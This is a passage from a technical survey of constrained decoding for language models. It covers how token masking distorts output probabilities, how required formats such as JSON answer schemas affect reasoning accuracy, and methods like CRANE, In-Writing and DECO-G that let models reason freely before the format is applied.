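| Maths problems with symbols | 80.2% | 39.9% | 40.2% | 2 |
| Database queries in SQL | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% | 1 |

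The perfect score on Countdown is little evidence of the model's ability, because the software that built the constraint did the arithmetic. The constraint required every equation to be true and the last one to equal the target, so it excluded every wrong answer.

Sudoku is more informative because the constraint enforced only the shape of the grid and the given digits, not the rule that each row, column and box must contain different digits. Without the constraint, nearly all the valid grids were correct (36.4 out of 38.0), and most of the grids it repaired were correct too. The model could evidently solve the puzzles but often broke the required format or changed a given digit.

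For database queries, the constraint enforced SQL grammar and the names of the tables and columns. It made valid the 28 per cent of queries that had been invalid, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. The model probably couldn't work out the right query for most of those questions, and the invalid syntax was a symptom of that. LLaDA shows the same contrast, gaining 60 points on Sudoku but less than half a point on SQL.

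These ratios describe net gains, since a constraint can also spoil an answer that would have been right.

### How masking distorts longer answers

One way for a mask to spoil an answer is to allow a token that leads somewhere the model never meant to go. Suppose a model wants to answer the August question with "Maybe February", and its tokenizer splits "Maybe" into "May" and "be". The format accepts only a month. In this invented example, the model gives these probabilities:

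- "May" has 0.60 as the first token, followed by "be" with 0.95 or the end of the answer with 0.05.
- "February" has 0.40 as the first token, always followed by the end of the answer.

The mask allows "May" because it is a month, then blocks "be", so the answer has to end there. Greedy decoding therefore gives "May", and sampling gives it 60 per cent of the time. Without the mask, the model would have written the right answer in the wrong format. With the mask, a format check can't detect the error because "May" is a valid month.

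A fairer way to impose the format would be to let the model write freely many times and keep only the valid answers. It would write "May" alone with probability 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 and "February" alone with probability 0.40, so February would make up 0.40 / 0.43, or 93 per cent, of the valid answers, and May 7 per cent. Masking gives a different result because it removes invalid text one token at a time, after the model has already written the start of the answer.

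The masked model writes May even though February is by far the model's most likely valid answer, so the ranking condition for one-token answers doesn't extend to longer ones.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, it produced one about 90 per cent of the time. When they added a grammar that accepts 00000 or any five-digit string starting with 1, only 30 per cent of the outputs ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000.

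### Sampling as if the model had chosen the format

To sample correctly from left to right, the software has to weight each token by its prospects:

p(v | text so far, valid) = p(v) × c(v) / (sum of p(u) × c(u) over all tokens u in V)

Here c(v) is the probability that the model, writing without constraints after v, would produce a valid text. Park and colleagues call this expected future grammaticality, while *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls it the survival probability. In the example, c is 0.05 for "May" and 1 for "February", so the weights are 0.03 and 0.40, which normalize to the correct 7 and 93 per cent.

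Ordinary masking treats c as 1 for every allowed token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng et al., 2026) proves that this gives the right probabilities at a step only if c is the same for all of them. If the model always stopped after naming a month, c would be 1 for both February and March in the earlier cases. Masking would then be exact, but March would still lead in the second case. Weighting by c removes the distortion from masking, but it doesn't make the model prefer the right month.

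Nie and colleagues measured the distortion in Qwen3-8B by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of outputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. In the example with "Maybe", the distance is 0.60 − 0.07 = 0.53. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets, it reached 0.996 in a setting where the unconstrained model would produce a valid string only about once in ten million attempts.

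Computing c is difficult because c depends on everything the model might write next. Nie and colleagues prove that computing it exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. Looking only one token ahead takes little compute, but it reduced the distance for brackets by just 14 per cent and gave worse results for some JSON formats.

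Park and colleagues proposed an approximation called ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures). It starts with c = 1 for every allowed token, as masking does, and adjusts these values after each output. If the first output in the example is "May", ASAp lowers c for "May" to 0.05, because 95 per cent of the probability after that token went to the blocked "be". The next output is then February with a probability of 93 per cent. With enough outputs, the estimates converge to the true values. In tests on writing programs and parsing sentences, the model often assigned a higher probability to ASAp's outputs than to those from masking.

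One output is enough here because there is only one dead end. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp can avoid an error only after encountering it, and that the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Later methods try to reach the same target faster. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces a series of valid outputs whose distribution gets steadily closer to the target. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which builds several partial outputs in parallel and reweights them as they grow. It guides them with an automaton, optionally combined with a simple statistical model of the language model, so it needs far fewer of them.

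Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training a small predictor of c for each grammar. They let the language model write 1,000 texts freely, recorded the parser's state at every token, and noted whether each finished text was valid. The predictor learns which states tend to lead to valid texts. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of the predictor's estimate to the logit of each allowed token.

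They compared the methods by KL divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. Averaged over their grammars, the predictor's divergence from the target was between a fifth and a quarter of masking's and about a tenth of ASAp's. ASAp converges to the target given enough samples, but with the number they allowed, it was further from the target than plain masking. It was also up to 20 times slower than masking, while the predictor took at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

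Constrained decoding distorts the output of diffusion models in a different way. Dang and Ermon's method samples exactly at each step, but then discards some of the tokens and predicts them again from the updated text. Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Twist, Don't Tilt* that the final result is generally biased even though each step is exact, because the chance of a valid ending changes whenever the model makes new predictions. They correct this bias with a form of sequential Monte Carlo.

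All these methods are designed to reproduce the model's own relative probabilities for valid answers. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards it for good complete outputs, which can change those probabilities.

A large distortion in a model's probabilities doesn't necessarily make it much less accurate. Lee and colleagues found that this distortion explains only a fraction of the accuracy that open models lose when they have to answer in a set format.

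## How required formats change accuracy

A model that answers a question correctly in ordinary prose may get it wrong when it has to reply in JSON. The format may only expose a representational failure, or it may cause a computational failure by leaving the model less room to write out its steps.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B, often reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in JSON, XML or a similar format. On classification tasks, where the model only picks from a list, the formats often didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it.

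Later work traced part of the loss to the prompts. In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from a company that sells software for constrained decoding, Kurt pointed out that one of the JSON prompts for joining the last letters of four names told the model to use a tool without naming the tool or mentioning JSON. With a clearer prompt, Llama-3-8B got 73 per cent right in JSON without constrained decoding and 77 per cent with it. An independent post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), accepted the criticism for this model, but not the broader claim that formats do no harm. When Tam and colleagues tested the newer GPT-4o-mini, it scored 91.7 per cent on school maths problems with an enforced schema and 94.6 per cent in free prose, but did slightly better with the schema on the last-letter task.

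### When the schema asks for the answer first

In one maths problem from *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Eliza earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much after that. She works 45 hours, so she earns 40 × 10 + 5 × 12 = 460 dollars.

Suppose a schema has an "answer" field followed by a "reasoning" field. After writing `{"answer":`, the model has to write the number next, so it must find the overtime rate, multiply twice and add without writing out any steps. In an invented example, it ignores the overtime rate, multiplies 45 by 10 and writes 450.

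If no hidden state contained 460 when the model wrote 450, this is a computational failure with respect to the total. It is also a silent error, because 450 is a valid number in the right field. In the reasoning field, the model may then write correct steps and arrive at 460 after it has already given its answer, or it may write steps that justify 450. If a hidden state did contain 460, the error would be a readout failure instead, and the output would look the same.

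With the fields in the opposite order, the model can write 10 × 1.2 = 12, then 5 × 12 = 60, then 400 + 60 = 460. It then only has to copy 460 into the answer field.

On the task with the names, Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every one of its JSON-mode responses. So its low score there reflects answering before reasoning at least as much as it reflects JSON. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect without JSON. A reasoning prompt called STAR stopped helping when the instructions required the conclusion first. Diffusion language models may be less vulnerable, since they can generate the reasoning before the answer even when the answer appears first in the text. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests them with an answer-first template.

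Removing the reasoning field can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave four commercial models 100 hard competition maths problems. GPT-4o got 56.3 per cent right in free prose and 17.0 per cent with a JSON schema that had only an answer field. Adding a reasoning field to the schema raised its score to 58.7 per cent. Both schemas use JSON, so JSON syntax can't explain the drop.

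The other three models lost at most about 5 percentage points with the answer-only schema, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better than in free prose. Fan requested the schema but did not enforce it, so these models may have written their working before the JSON.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Asking for a format in the prompt can change a model's answer, and enforcing that format with constrained decoding can change it again. Lee and colleagues measured these effects separately. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Each model answered in free prose, then with a prompt that requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, then with the same prompt and constrained decoding. The schemas asked for the reasoning before the answer.

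On average, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. The request therefore accounted for about 71 per cent of the total loss.

Statistical tests on each combination of model, task and format gave similar results. Of the 72 combinations, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of these, requesting the format was enough to produce the effect, and in the other 3 it appeared only when the format was enforced.

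Enforcement sharply reduced accuracy in some cases, which these averages obscure. On maths in JSON, SmolLM3-3B lost about 12 points without enforcement and 23 with it. Lee and colleagues also tested four commercial models. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 3 points on maths in XML without enforcement and 59 with it. Under the constraint, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano did not have this problem with the same prompt and constraint. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON.

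*Inference for Reasoning Models* found the opposite split. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies agree fairly well on Qwen3-8B, for which Lee and colleagues found an extra drop of about 2 points from enforcement. They disagree mainly because of Llama-3.1-8B, which Lee and colleagues did not test. The 71 and 29 per cent figures are for six models and may therefore not hold for others.

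*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that enforcing a format does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. In its experiments, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding, with gains of up to 17.4 per cent.

For greedy decoding, this follows if only answers in the expected format count as correct, because a mask can't change an output that was already valid. But it can turn a right answer in an invalid format into a wrong one, as in the "Maybe February" example. The disagreement is partly about scoring, because Lee and colleagues counted right answers whether or not the format was valid and so could detect this kind of loss.

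Enforcing a format that the prompt doesn't request is usually a bad idea. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, gave models a passage and a question, and used constrained decoding to force a JSON answer. Under this constraint, the base version of Mistral 7B answered 71.5 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt explained the format, and 4.6 per cent when the prompt was written for free prose. Models trained to follow instructions were mostly affected much less, and Phi-3's accuracy even rose from 63.2 to 70.0 per cent.

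### Less room to reason

Evidence from open models suggests that required formats lower accuracy more by reducing reasoning than by causing representational failures, in which a model reaches the right answer but writes it badly. Lee and colleagues found that 71 per cent of formatted responses were shorter than the free ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong least often when the length hardly changed, and more than 40 per cent of the time when the format shortened or lengthened the response most. Most of the accuracy loss disappeared when the models could reason freely before formatting.

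When asked for a specific format, models gave wrong answers to about 24 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly in free prose. But Lee and colleagues took one random sample per question, so some answers would have changed on a second attempt in any format. Many wrong answers also became right, because the average score fell by only about 4 points from 61.5 per cent, while losing 24 per cent of the correct answers would have lowered it by about 15.

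Size explains some of the differences between models. Without enforcement, formats lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.8 for Qwen3-32B, and by 3.5 points for OLMo 3 7B and 0.9 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The differences between the two families are larger than the differences within them, so training must matter too. Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained 1 to 3 points on average when asked for a format.

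Fan found a much larger drop in accuracy when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to follow a long JSON schema with fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. As a control, Fan used detailed prose instructions to request the same content without JSON.

| Model | Free prose | Detailed prose instructions | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
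| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, are almost equally accurate in free prose, but only Haiku loses accuracy with the schema. Fan argues that Haiku has less spare capacity for handling the schema, because on problems that both models solved, it needed a median of 665 tokens and Sonnet needed 94.

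Much of the accuracy lost in JSON was due to the token limit. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49 per cent of Haiku's JSON responses, and nearly all of these were scored as wrong. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku's accuracy in JSON reached 84.0 per cent, less than 5 points below its accuracy in free prose. These failures are computational because the response ends before the model works out the answer, but a higher limit prevents most of them.

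The token limit and the schema probably explain why the two studies disagree about Haiku. Lee and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and used schemas with only two fields, and Haiku scored about 1 point higher on maths when asked for JSON. In a separate set of runs by Fan, Haiku was also slightly more accurate with a schema that had one reasoning field than in free prose.

GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy for a different reason. The length limit cut off none of its responses, and raising the limit changed its score only from 34 to 36 per cent. The size of the schema mattered more. The model scored 59.0 per cent in free prose, 58.3 with one JSON reasoning field, 47.1 with a list of structured steps and 36.3 with the long schema.

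Fan classified 81 cases in which the model answered correctly in free prose but wrongly with the long schema. In 30, the model left out part of the reasoning. In 22 it made an arithmetic error, in 21 it took the wrong approach, and in 6 it answered too early. The other two answers were nonsense. None was a correct value written in the wrong notation. If the labels are right, nearly all of these failures are computational, although such labels can depend heavily on who assigns them and how.

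The difference between the Claude models is less certain than it appears in the table. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the long schema, it scored 60 and 63 per cent, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes this to changes in the service that runs the model, but Sonnet's accuracy with long schemas remains uncertain.

The effect of format may also depend on how difficult the problems are. On school maths problems, JSON changed none of the four models' scores by more than 4 points. On 133 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the larger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent with JSON, though this difference could be due to chance.

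### When a reasoning field helps

A reasoning field should help when the answer takes several steps. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared output formats on simple tasks such as two-step sums and tracking who holds an object. Average accuracy across four small models was 26.8 per cent with an answer-only schema and 36.5 per cent with a field for a short rationale. The comparison used only 20 problems of each type, but the gain is consistent with GPT-4o's recovery in the maths test.

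Schall and de Melo, by contrast, found that all eleven models did worse on their reading test when a "thinking" field was added before the answer field. Phi-3, for example, fell from 63.2 to 36.8 per cent.

A difference between the tasks could explain this. The reading questions come from SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase in the passage, so the model has little to work out. Schall and de Melo also limited responses on SQuAD to 64 tokens. If the same limit applied here, an explanation could have used up the tokens before the answer began.

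A required reasoning field can make a model do more reasoning than it would in free prose. On the logic puzzles, 16 per cent of the free responses from OLMo 3.1 32B were guesses with no working. Lee and colleagues found that the formats prevented these guesses, which explains most of the model's gains on the puzzles.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Using open models with 4 to 8 billion weights, Schall and de Melo compared base models, which are trained only to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. They conclude that constrained decoding often helps base models and often hurts instruction-tuned ones. The table gives their results on SQuAD.

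| Model family | Base, free | Base, constrained | Tuned, free | Tuned, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 59.6% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek | 75.9% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4% | 58.1% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0% | 38.0% | 59.4% | 50.6% |

All the tuned models lost accuracy, including Phi-3, which has no base version in the test. Only two of the five base models gained accuracy, and the other three lost more than any tuned model did. Two of the five base models also gained on an instruction-following test.

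The pattern nearly reversed on a third test, in which models wrote short biographies and were scored on the share of their factual claims that were correct. Five of the six tuned models scored higher with the constraint, though most of them also made fewer claims. The results therefore don't support a general rule that constraints help base models and harm tuned ones.

Schall and de Melo suggest that the constraint forces models away from the natural phrases they are more likely to produce and into lower-confidence answers. They found that, on questions where only the unconstrained answer was right, the first token of the answer usually had a lower probability under the constraint. But an unconstrained answer can open with a predictable word such as "The", while a constrained one has to start with the answer itself, so the lower probability doesn't show that the model's confidence in the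 answer had fallen.

### How scoring changes the measured loss

Under the SQuAD scoring rule, a response was also correct if it contained the right phrase anywhere. This favors free responses, which can run to 64 tokens and mention several phrases, over short answer fields, which usually hold only one. Some of the measured drop in accuracy may therefore come from the scoring rule.

Other scoring rules penalise formatted answers. Lee and colleagues first scored the maths problems with a program that extracted each answer and compared it with the reference, and found that formats lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 points. When they used a language model to judge whether the two answers were mathematically equivalent, the drop was 6.6 points. About a third of the apparent loss had come from the program rejecting answers such as "10%" where the reference was 10, or 864 where the reference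 included square inches.

The scoring method also affects the measured accuracy of free-prose answers. Kurt rescored one set of recorded responses from Tam and colleagues, in which Llama-3-8B had joined the last letters of names. Accuracy was 35 per cent with a strict matching pattern, 61 per cent with a more flexible one, and 57 per cent with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract the answers. Comparing strictly scored prose with constrained JSON would have made the constraint look far more helpful than it was.

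### What more valid outputs do and do not show

Enforcing a required format can make more outputs valid, meaning that software can read them, without making more of them correct. In the averages from Lee and colleagues, enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent, while accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3 to 55.7 per cent.

Enforcing the format could still have been worthwhile, because those accuracy figures include correct answers in broken formats, which a program may be unable to use. If validity and correctness were unrelated, enforcement would have raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from about 32 to 51 per cent. A developer needs to measure that share directly to judge a constraint.

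In the main test, Ray gave 1,000 problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights and compared a prompt that asked for JSON with an enforced answer-only schema. The figures for invalid outputs in this table come from subtraction.

| Output | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid and wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid, with the right value | 7.7% | 0% |
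| Invalid and wrong | 30.8% | 0% |

With the schema, the share of answers that were both valid and correct fell by one percentage point. It would have risen to 19.7 per cent if the schema had only fixed the format of each answer. But the schema also replaced many visible failures with wrong answers in a valid format, which are harder to notice, and some correct answers were lost.

Two-step sums account for much of this. When Ray requested JSON without enforcing a schema, the models gave the right value for 32.2 per cent of these sums, but mostly in invalid outputs. With the schema, they got 5.3 per cent right. The invalid outputs may have contained written working, which an answer-only schema leaves no room for. If so, the schema caused computational failures.

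The effect varied between models. Accuracy fell 20 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 12 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but rose about 6 for SmolLM2-1.7B. It fell 15 points for the larger Qwen2.5-3B, which was tested separately. SmolLM2 did poorly when Ray only requested JSON, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

Ray also ran a test closer to real use, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn requests such as "Schedule a 30 minute meeting with Leo" into calendar entries. All 200 entries were valid whether Ray requested the schema or enforced it, but 91.5 per cent were right when the schema was requested and 48.0 per cent when it was enforced. In one case, the model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but set the duration to 180 minutes.

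All 104 wrong entries under the enforced schema had the wrong duration. These duration errors are representational failures, because the prompt states the number and the model only has to copy it. They are also silent errors, since a calendar program would book the three-hour meeting.

Masking alone probably did not cause this drop, because the entries were already valid without it. The decoder may have enforced extra rules that the validity check did not cover, such as a fixed order of fields.

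The instructions may also have differed. The prompt that Ray prints doesn't list the schema's field names, and a small model is very unlikely to have guessed them correctly 200 times. The result shows that a system with an enforced schema can perform much worse, but it doesn't show that blocking invalid tokens was the cause.

Other tests found little change in either direction. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested four open models on customer orders, with a schema that was either enforced or only requested in the prompt. Enforcement changed the accuracy of the orders' content by between −1.7 and +4.3 points. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 83.0 to 81.3 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 25 points in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gained slightly here, so the effect of enforcement depends on the task as well as the model.

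The choice of notation can change how many outputs are silently wrong, even when nearly all of them are valid. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to turn pizza orders into structured records, using six notations for the same content. One uses ordinary words, as in "pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni", and another uses symbols, as in "p 1 +cheese pepperoni". They tested the models on 1,357 orders written by people. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-0.8B with four of the notations, averaged over five training runs.

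| Notation | Right | Silently wrong | Unreadable | Order refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Symbols | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Nested brackets | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| JSON | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

JSON gave the fewest unreadable outputs but more than three times as many silent errors as ordinary words did. The smaller model, LFM2.5-350M, also made more silent errors in JSON (19.1 per cent) than in words (10.0 per cent).

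Negation explains part of the difference. In the word notation, the model can write "no onions" much as the customer said it, while in the bracket notation it has to turn the phrase into a special construct. Qwen made silent errors with negation in 0.2 per cent of orders in the word notation and 2.0 per cent in the bracket notation. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the word and symbol notations need almost the same number of tokens.

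This looks like a conversion failure, since the errors almost disappear when the model doesn't have to convert the phrase. But Ahmed and colleagues trained a separate model for each notation, so the models may also have learned to read the orders differently.

Constrained decoding would remove the unreadable outputs, though Ahmed and colleagues did not test it. Even if every unreadable output in the word notation became a silent error, the total would be 9.1 per cent, still below the 10.3 per cent for brackets and 14.9 per cent for JSON.

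## Reasoning freely first and fixing the format last

Required formats lower accuracy mainly when they restrict a model's reasoning. Several methods therefore let the model reason in ordinary prose and apply the format only to the answer. None of them changes the model's weights, and they differ mostly in how the software determines when the reasoning is over.

### What a strict format rules out

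*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal argument for why models need this freedom. Suppose a model must decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another, and the format accepts only "0" or "1". The model then has to answer after a single pass through its layers. The number of layers is fixed, but the number of links to follow can grow with the network.

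Earlier work had shown that one run of such a model can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by certain circuits of fixed depth. The network question is among the hardest problems in NL, a class that contains TC⁰, and most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly in one run for networks of every size. The same argument applies to any format that allows only a finite list of answers, because such a format limits the number of runs.

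Written steps remove this limit. For any calculation that a computer can do in a reasonable number of steps, some model with a fixed number of layers can reproduce it by writing out about as many steps. Banerjee and colleagues therefore enlarge the grammar. If G describes the valid answers and R describes the reasoning, the new grammar is:

G_new → R G

Under the strict format, the failure is computational. The theorem doesn't cover formats with infinitely many valid outputs, such as JSON with a reasoning field. It also concerns what happens as inputs grow, so it can't predict how a particular model will do on a particular question.

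### Switching the constraint on and off

A mask can't enforce "any reasoning, then an answer" by itself. *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models* (Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro, 2026) proves that a grammar for this format never blocks an ordinary token, since any token could still belong to the reasoning. The grammar can only stop the model from ending its response. In the paper's early trials, this always made the model write until it reached the token limit.

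CRANE, the method of Banerjee and colleagues, solves this with two delimiters, << and >>. The model writes freely until it produces <<. The software then masks every token that would break the answer grammar until the model writes >>. This can happen several times in one response. In an invented example, someone buys n boxes of k pens and gives away g pens, and the model writes "The total is <<n*k>>, which leaves <<n*k - g>>." Worked examples in the prompt show the model where to put the delimiters.

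The main test used school maths problems with variables in place of numbers. A solver checked whether each formula was equivalent to the reference answer, so the same formula written differently still counted as correct. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Mask from the start | Free reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
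| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

Across all nine, CRANE scored 2 to 10 percentage points higher than free reasoning and 3 to 18 points higher than a mask from the start. It used 131 to 269 tokens per answer, at most 24 more than free reasoning, while a mask from the start used only 17 to 36.

Some of the gain may come from preventing mistakes in content, because the constraint also blocked variables that did not appear in the problem. CRANE doesn't guarantee a usable answer either. Depending on the model, 88 to 100 per cent of its formulas were valid.

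### Waiting until the reasoning is over

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method called In-Writing. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and a mask then constrains the rest of the output. In one example, Llama 3 8B tracked dancers who kept swapping partners and correctly concluded "Helga!", but the question asked for the letter of an option. With In-Writing, the model went on to write {"final_answer": "A"}, which is Helga's letter.

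In-Writing added 10 to 20 tokens and 0.5 to 1.5 seconds per answer, but the choice of trigger matters. When an opening brace could trigger the mask, small models sometimes wrote a brace in the middle of a calculation and then had to answer immediately. With this trigger, Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 73.8 per cent when a second model extracted its answer from free text.

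The remedy is to use as triggers only the tokens that normally end a response. *Constrained Decoding* reports a later test with these triggers in which the same model scored 75.8 per cent, though the prompts also differed. A model that repeats itself may never produce one of these tokens, so the software also needs to limit the length of the free part.

### A second model as converter

In two-pass conversion, one model solves the problem in prose and a second model restates the answer in the required format. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku as the converter in their 2024 study. Nguyen and colleagues re-examined the recorded outputs for Llama 3 8B and found that the converter had repaired many answers in one task and made many unreadable in another.

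The first task was to join the last letters of several names. The exact answer appeared in 46.8 per cent of the original responses and 70.1 per cent of the converted ones, partly because the converter removed hyphens and spaces between the letters. The second was to choose a medical diagnosis from 49 options. The two-pass method scored 12 per cent on this task, although 49.1 per cent of the converted answers contained the right diagnosis. The scoring parser rejected some answers because the converter had added an introductory phrase.

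This problem also affects the comparison with In-Writing. In-Writing's largest advantage over two-pass conversion was 27 points, for Gemma 2 9B on the same diagnosis task, and much of that difference may come from the converter's phrasing. On GSM8K, In-Writing was ahead by only 3.2 points for Llama and 0.4 for Gemma.

Masking the converter's output prevents such introductions. *Constrained Decoding* tested this on the last-letter task with Qwen3-32B as the converter. The mask raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points across six models that had solved the problems without worked examples. The converter received the same reasoning with and without the mask, so the improvement must come from the final step.

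The second model has to read the whole solution, which nearly doubles the number of tokens used. Nguyen and colleagues also ask why anyone with access to a larger model would use it only to reformat a smaller model's answers.

### Forcing an answer when the tokens run out

If a model reaches its token limit in the middle of a calculation, it may leave no answer to convert. Hammal and colleagues avoid this by keeping a provisional answer ready. Alongside the free text, the software maintains a branch that breaks off and begins a fixed phrase, "The answer is:". At each step, it calculates a penalty for starting the phrase at that point:

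penalty = p(most likely token) − p(most likely token that can start the phrase)

If this penalty is lower than the current branch's, the software replaces the branch with a new one that starts here. Otherwise, it extends the current branch by one token. It saves each completed answer and then starts another branch. When the free text ends or the tokens run out, the software returns the latest answer, completing it first if necessary.

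In one problem, James has 6 more candies than Robert, and John has 54, twice as many as Robert. Robert has 27 and James has 33, so John has 21 more than James. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, ran out of tokens just before the subtraction. The forced phrase interrupted its sentence, but the model still gave the correct answer: "Since John has 54 candies and The answer is: 21."

The next table compares this method with free reasoning and with a mask that requires an immediate answer. For this method, the table uses the version that measures the penalty in log-probabilities and returns the last branch.

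| OLMo 2 13B and task | Immediate answer | Free reasoning | Forced ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, GSM8K | 18.6% | 60.8% | 69.9% |
| Base model, harder maths | 9.6% | 12.2% | 14.0% |
| Instruction-tuned, GSM8K | 16.1% | 84.9% | 87.7% |
| Instruction-tuned, harder maths | 11.6% | 38.0% | 39.2% |
| Instruction-tuned, science multiple choice | 79.5% | 83.7% | 83.9% |

The base model finished only 84 per cent of its free GSM8K responses within the limit, so a forced ending could supply many missing answers. The instruction-tuned model finished all of its responses, so its gain of 2.8 points has a different cause. In one response, it correctly concluded that "you can make 576 hash browns out of 96 potatoes", but the scoring program took the last number, 96, as the answer. The fixed phrase made the intended answer clear.

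Letting the model finish and then adding the masked phrase is simpler and gives much of the benefit. On GSM8K, this method scored 69.1 per cent with the base model and 87.7 per cent with the tuned one. The branching method's main advantage is that it always returns an answer, but it must score two continuations at each step.

The software must also not stop too early. When it returned the branch with the lowest penalty instead of the last one, the tuned model's GSM8K score fell to 38.0 per cent. These responses tended to skip steps and give an intermediate result.

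### Taking the format out of the prompt

Since merely asking for a format can lower accuracy, Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, remove it from the task prompt. Their method, DECO-G, gives the format to a separate, much simpler model, which adjusts the probability of each possible next token:

p_new(v) ∝ p(v) × c(v)^γ

Here c(v) is the estimated chance that the finished text will fit the format if v comes next, and γ controls the strength of the adjustment. With γ = 1, the adjustment is the weighting by future validity described earlier for constrained decoding. DECO-G gets the estimate from a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of token sequences simple enough to sum the probabilities of all possible continuations. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B was about to end with "The total number", DECO-G raised the probability of "final",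 which led to the required phrase "The final answer is".

The simple model must be trained on suitable text. Deng and colleagues trained DECO-G's simple model on more than a million responses to task instructions, whereas an earlier method, Ctrl-G, used text that the language model had written without a task. On GSM8K, Ctrl-G's training pushed the answer phrase to the start of the response, which left no room for reasoning, and accuracy was only 60.6 per cent. In one question, two lottery tickets had a 20 and a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the task was to find the chance that both win. Ctrl-G immediately gave 0.36, while DECO-G worked through 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and answered 12 per cent.

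| Model | Format requested in prose | JSON requested and enforced | DECO-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3% | 75.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6% | 79.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.5% | 90.6% | 91.7% |

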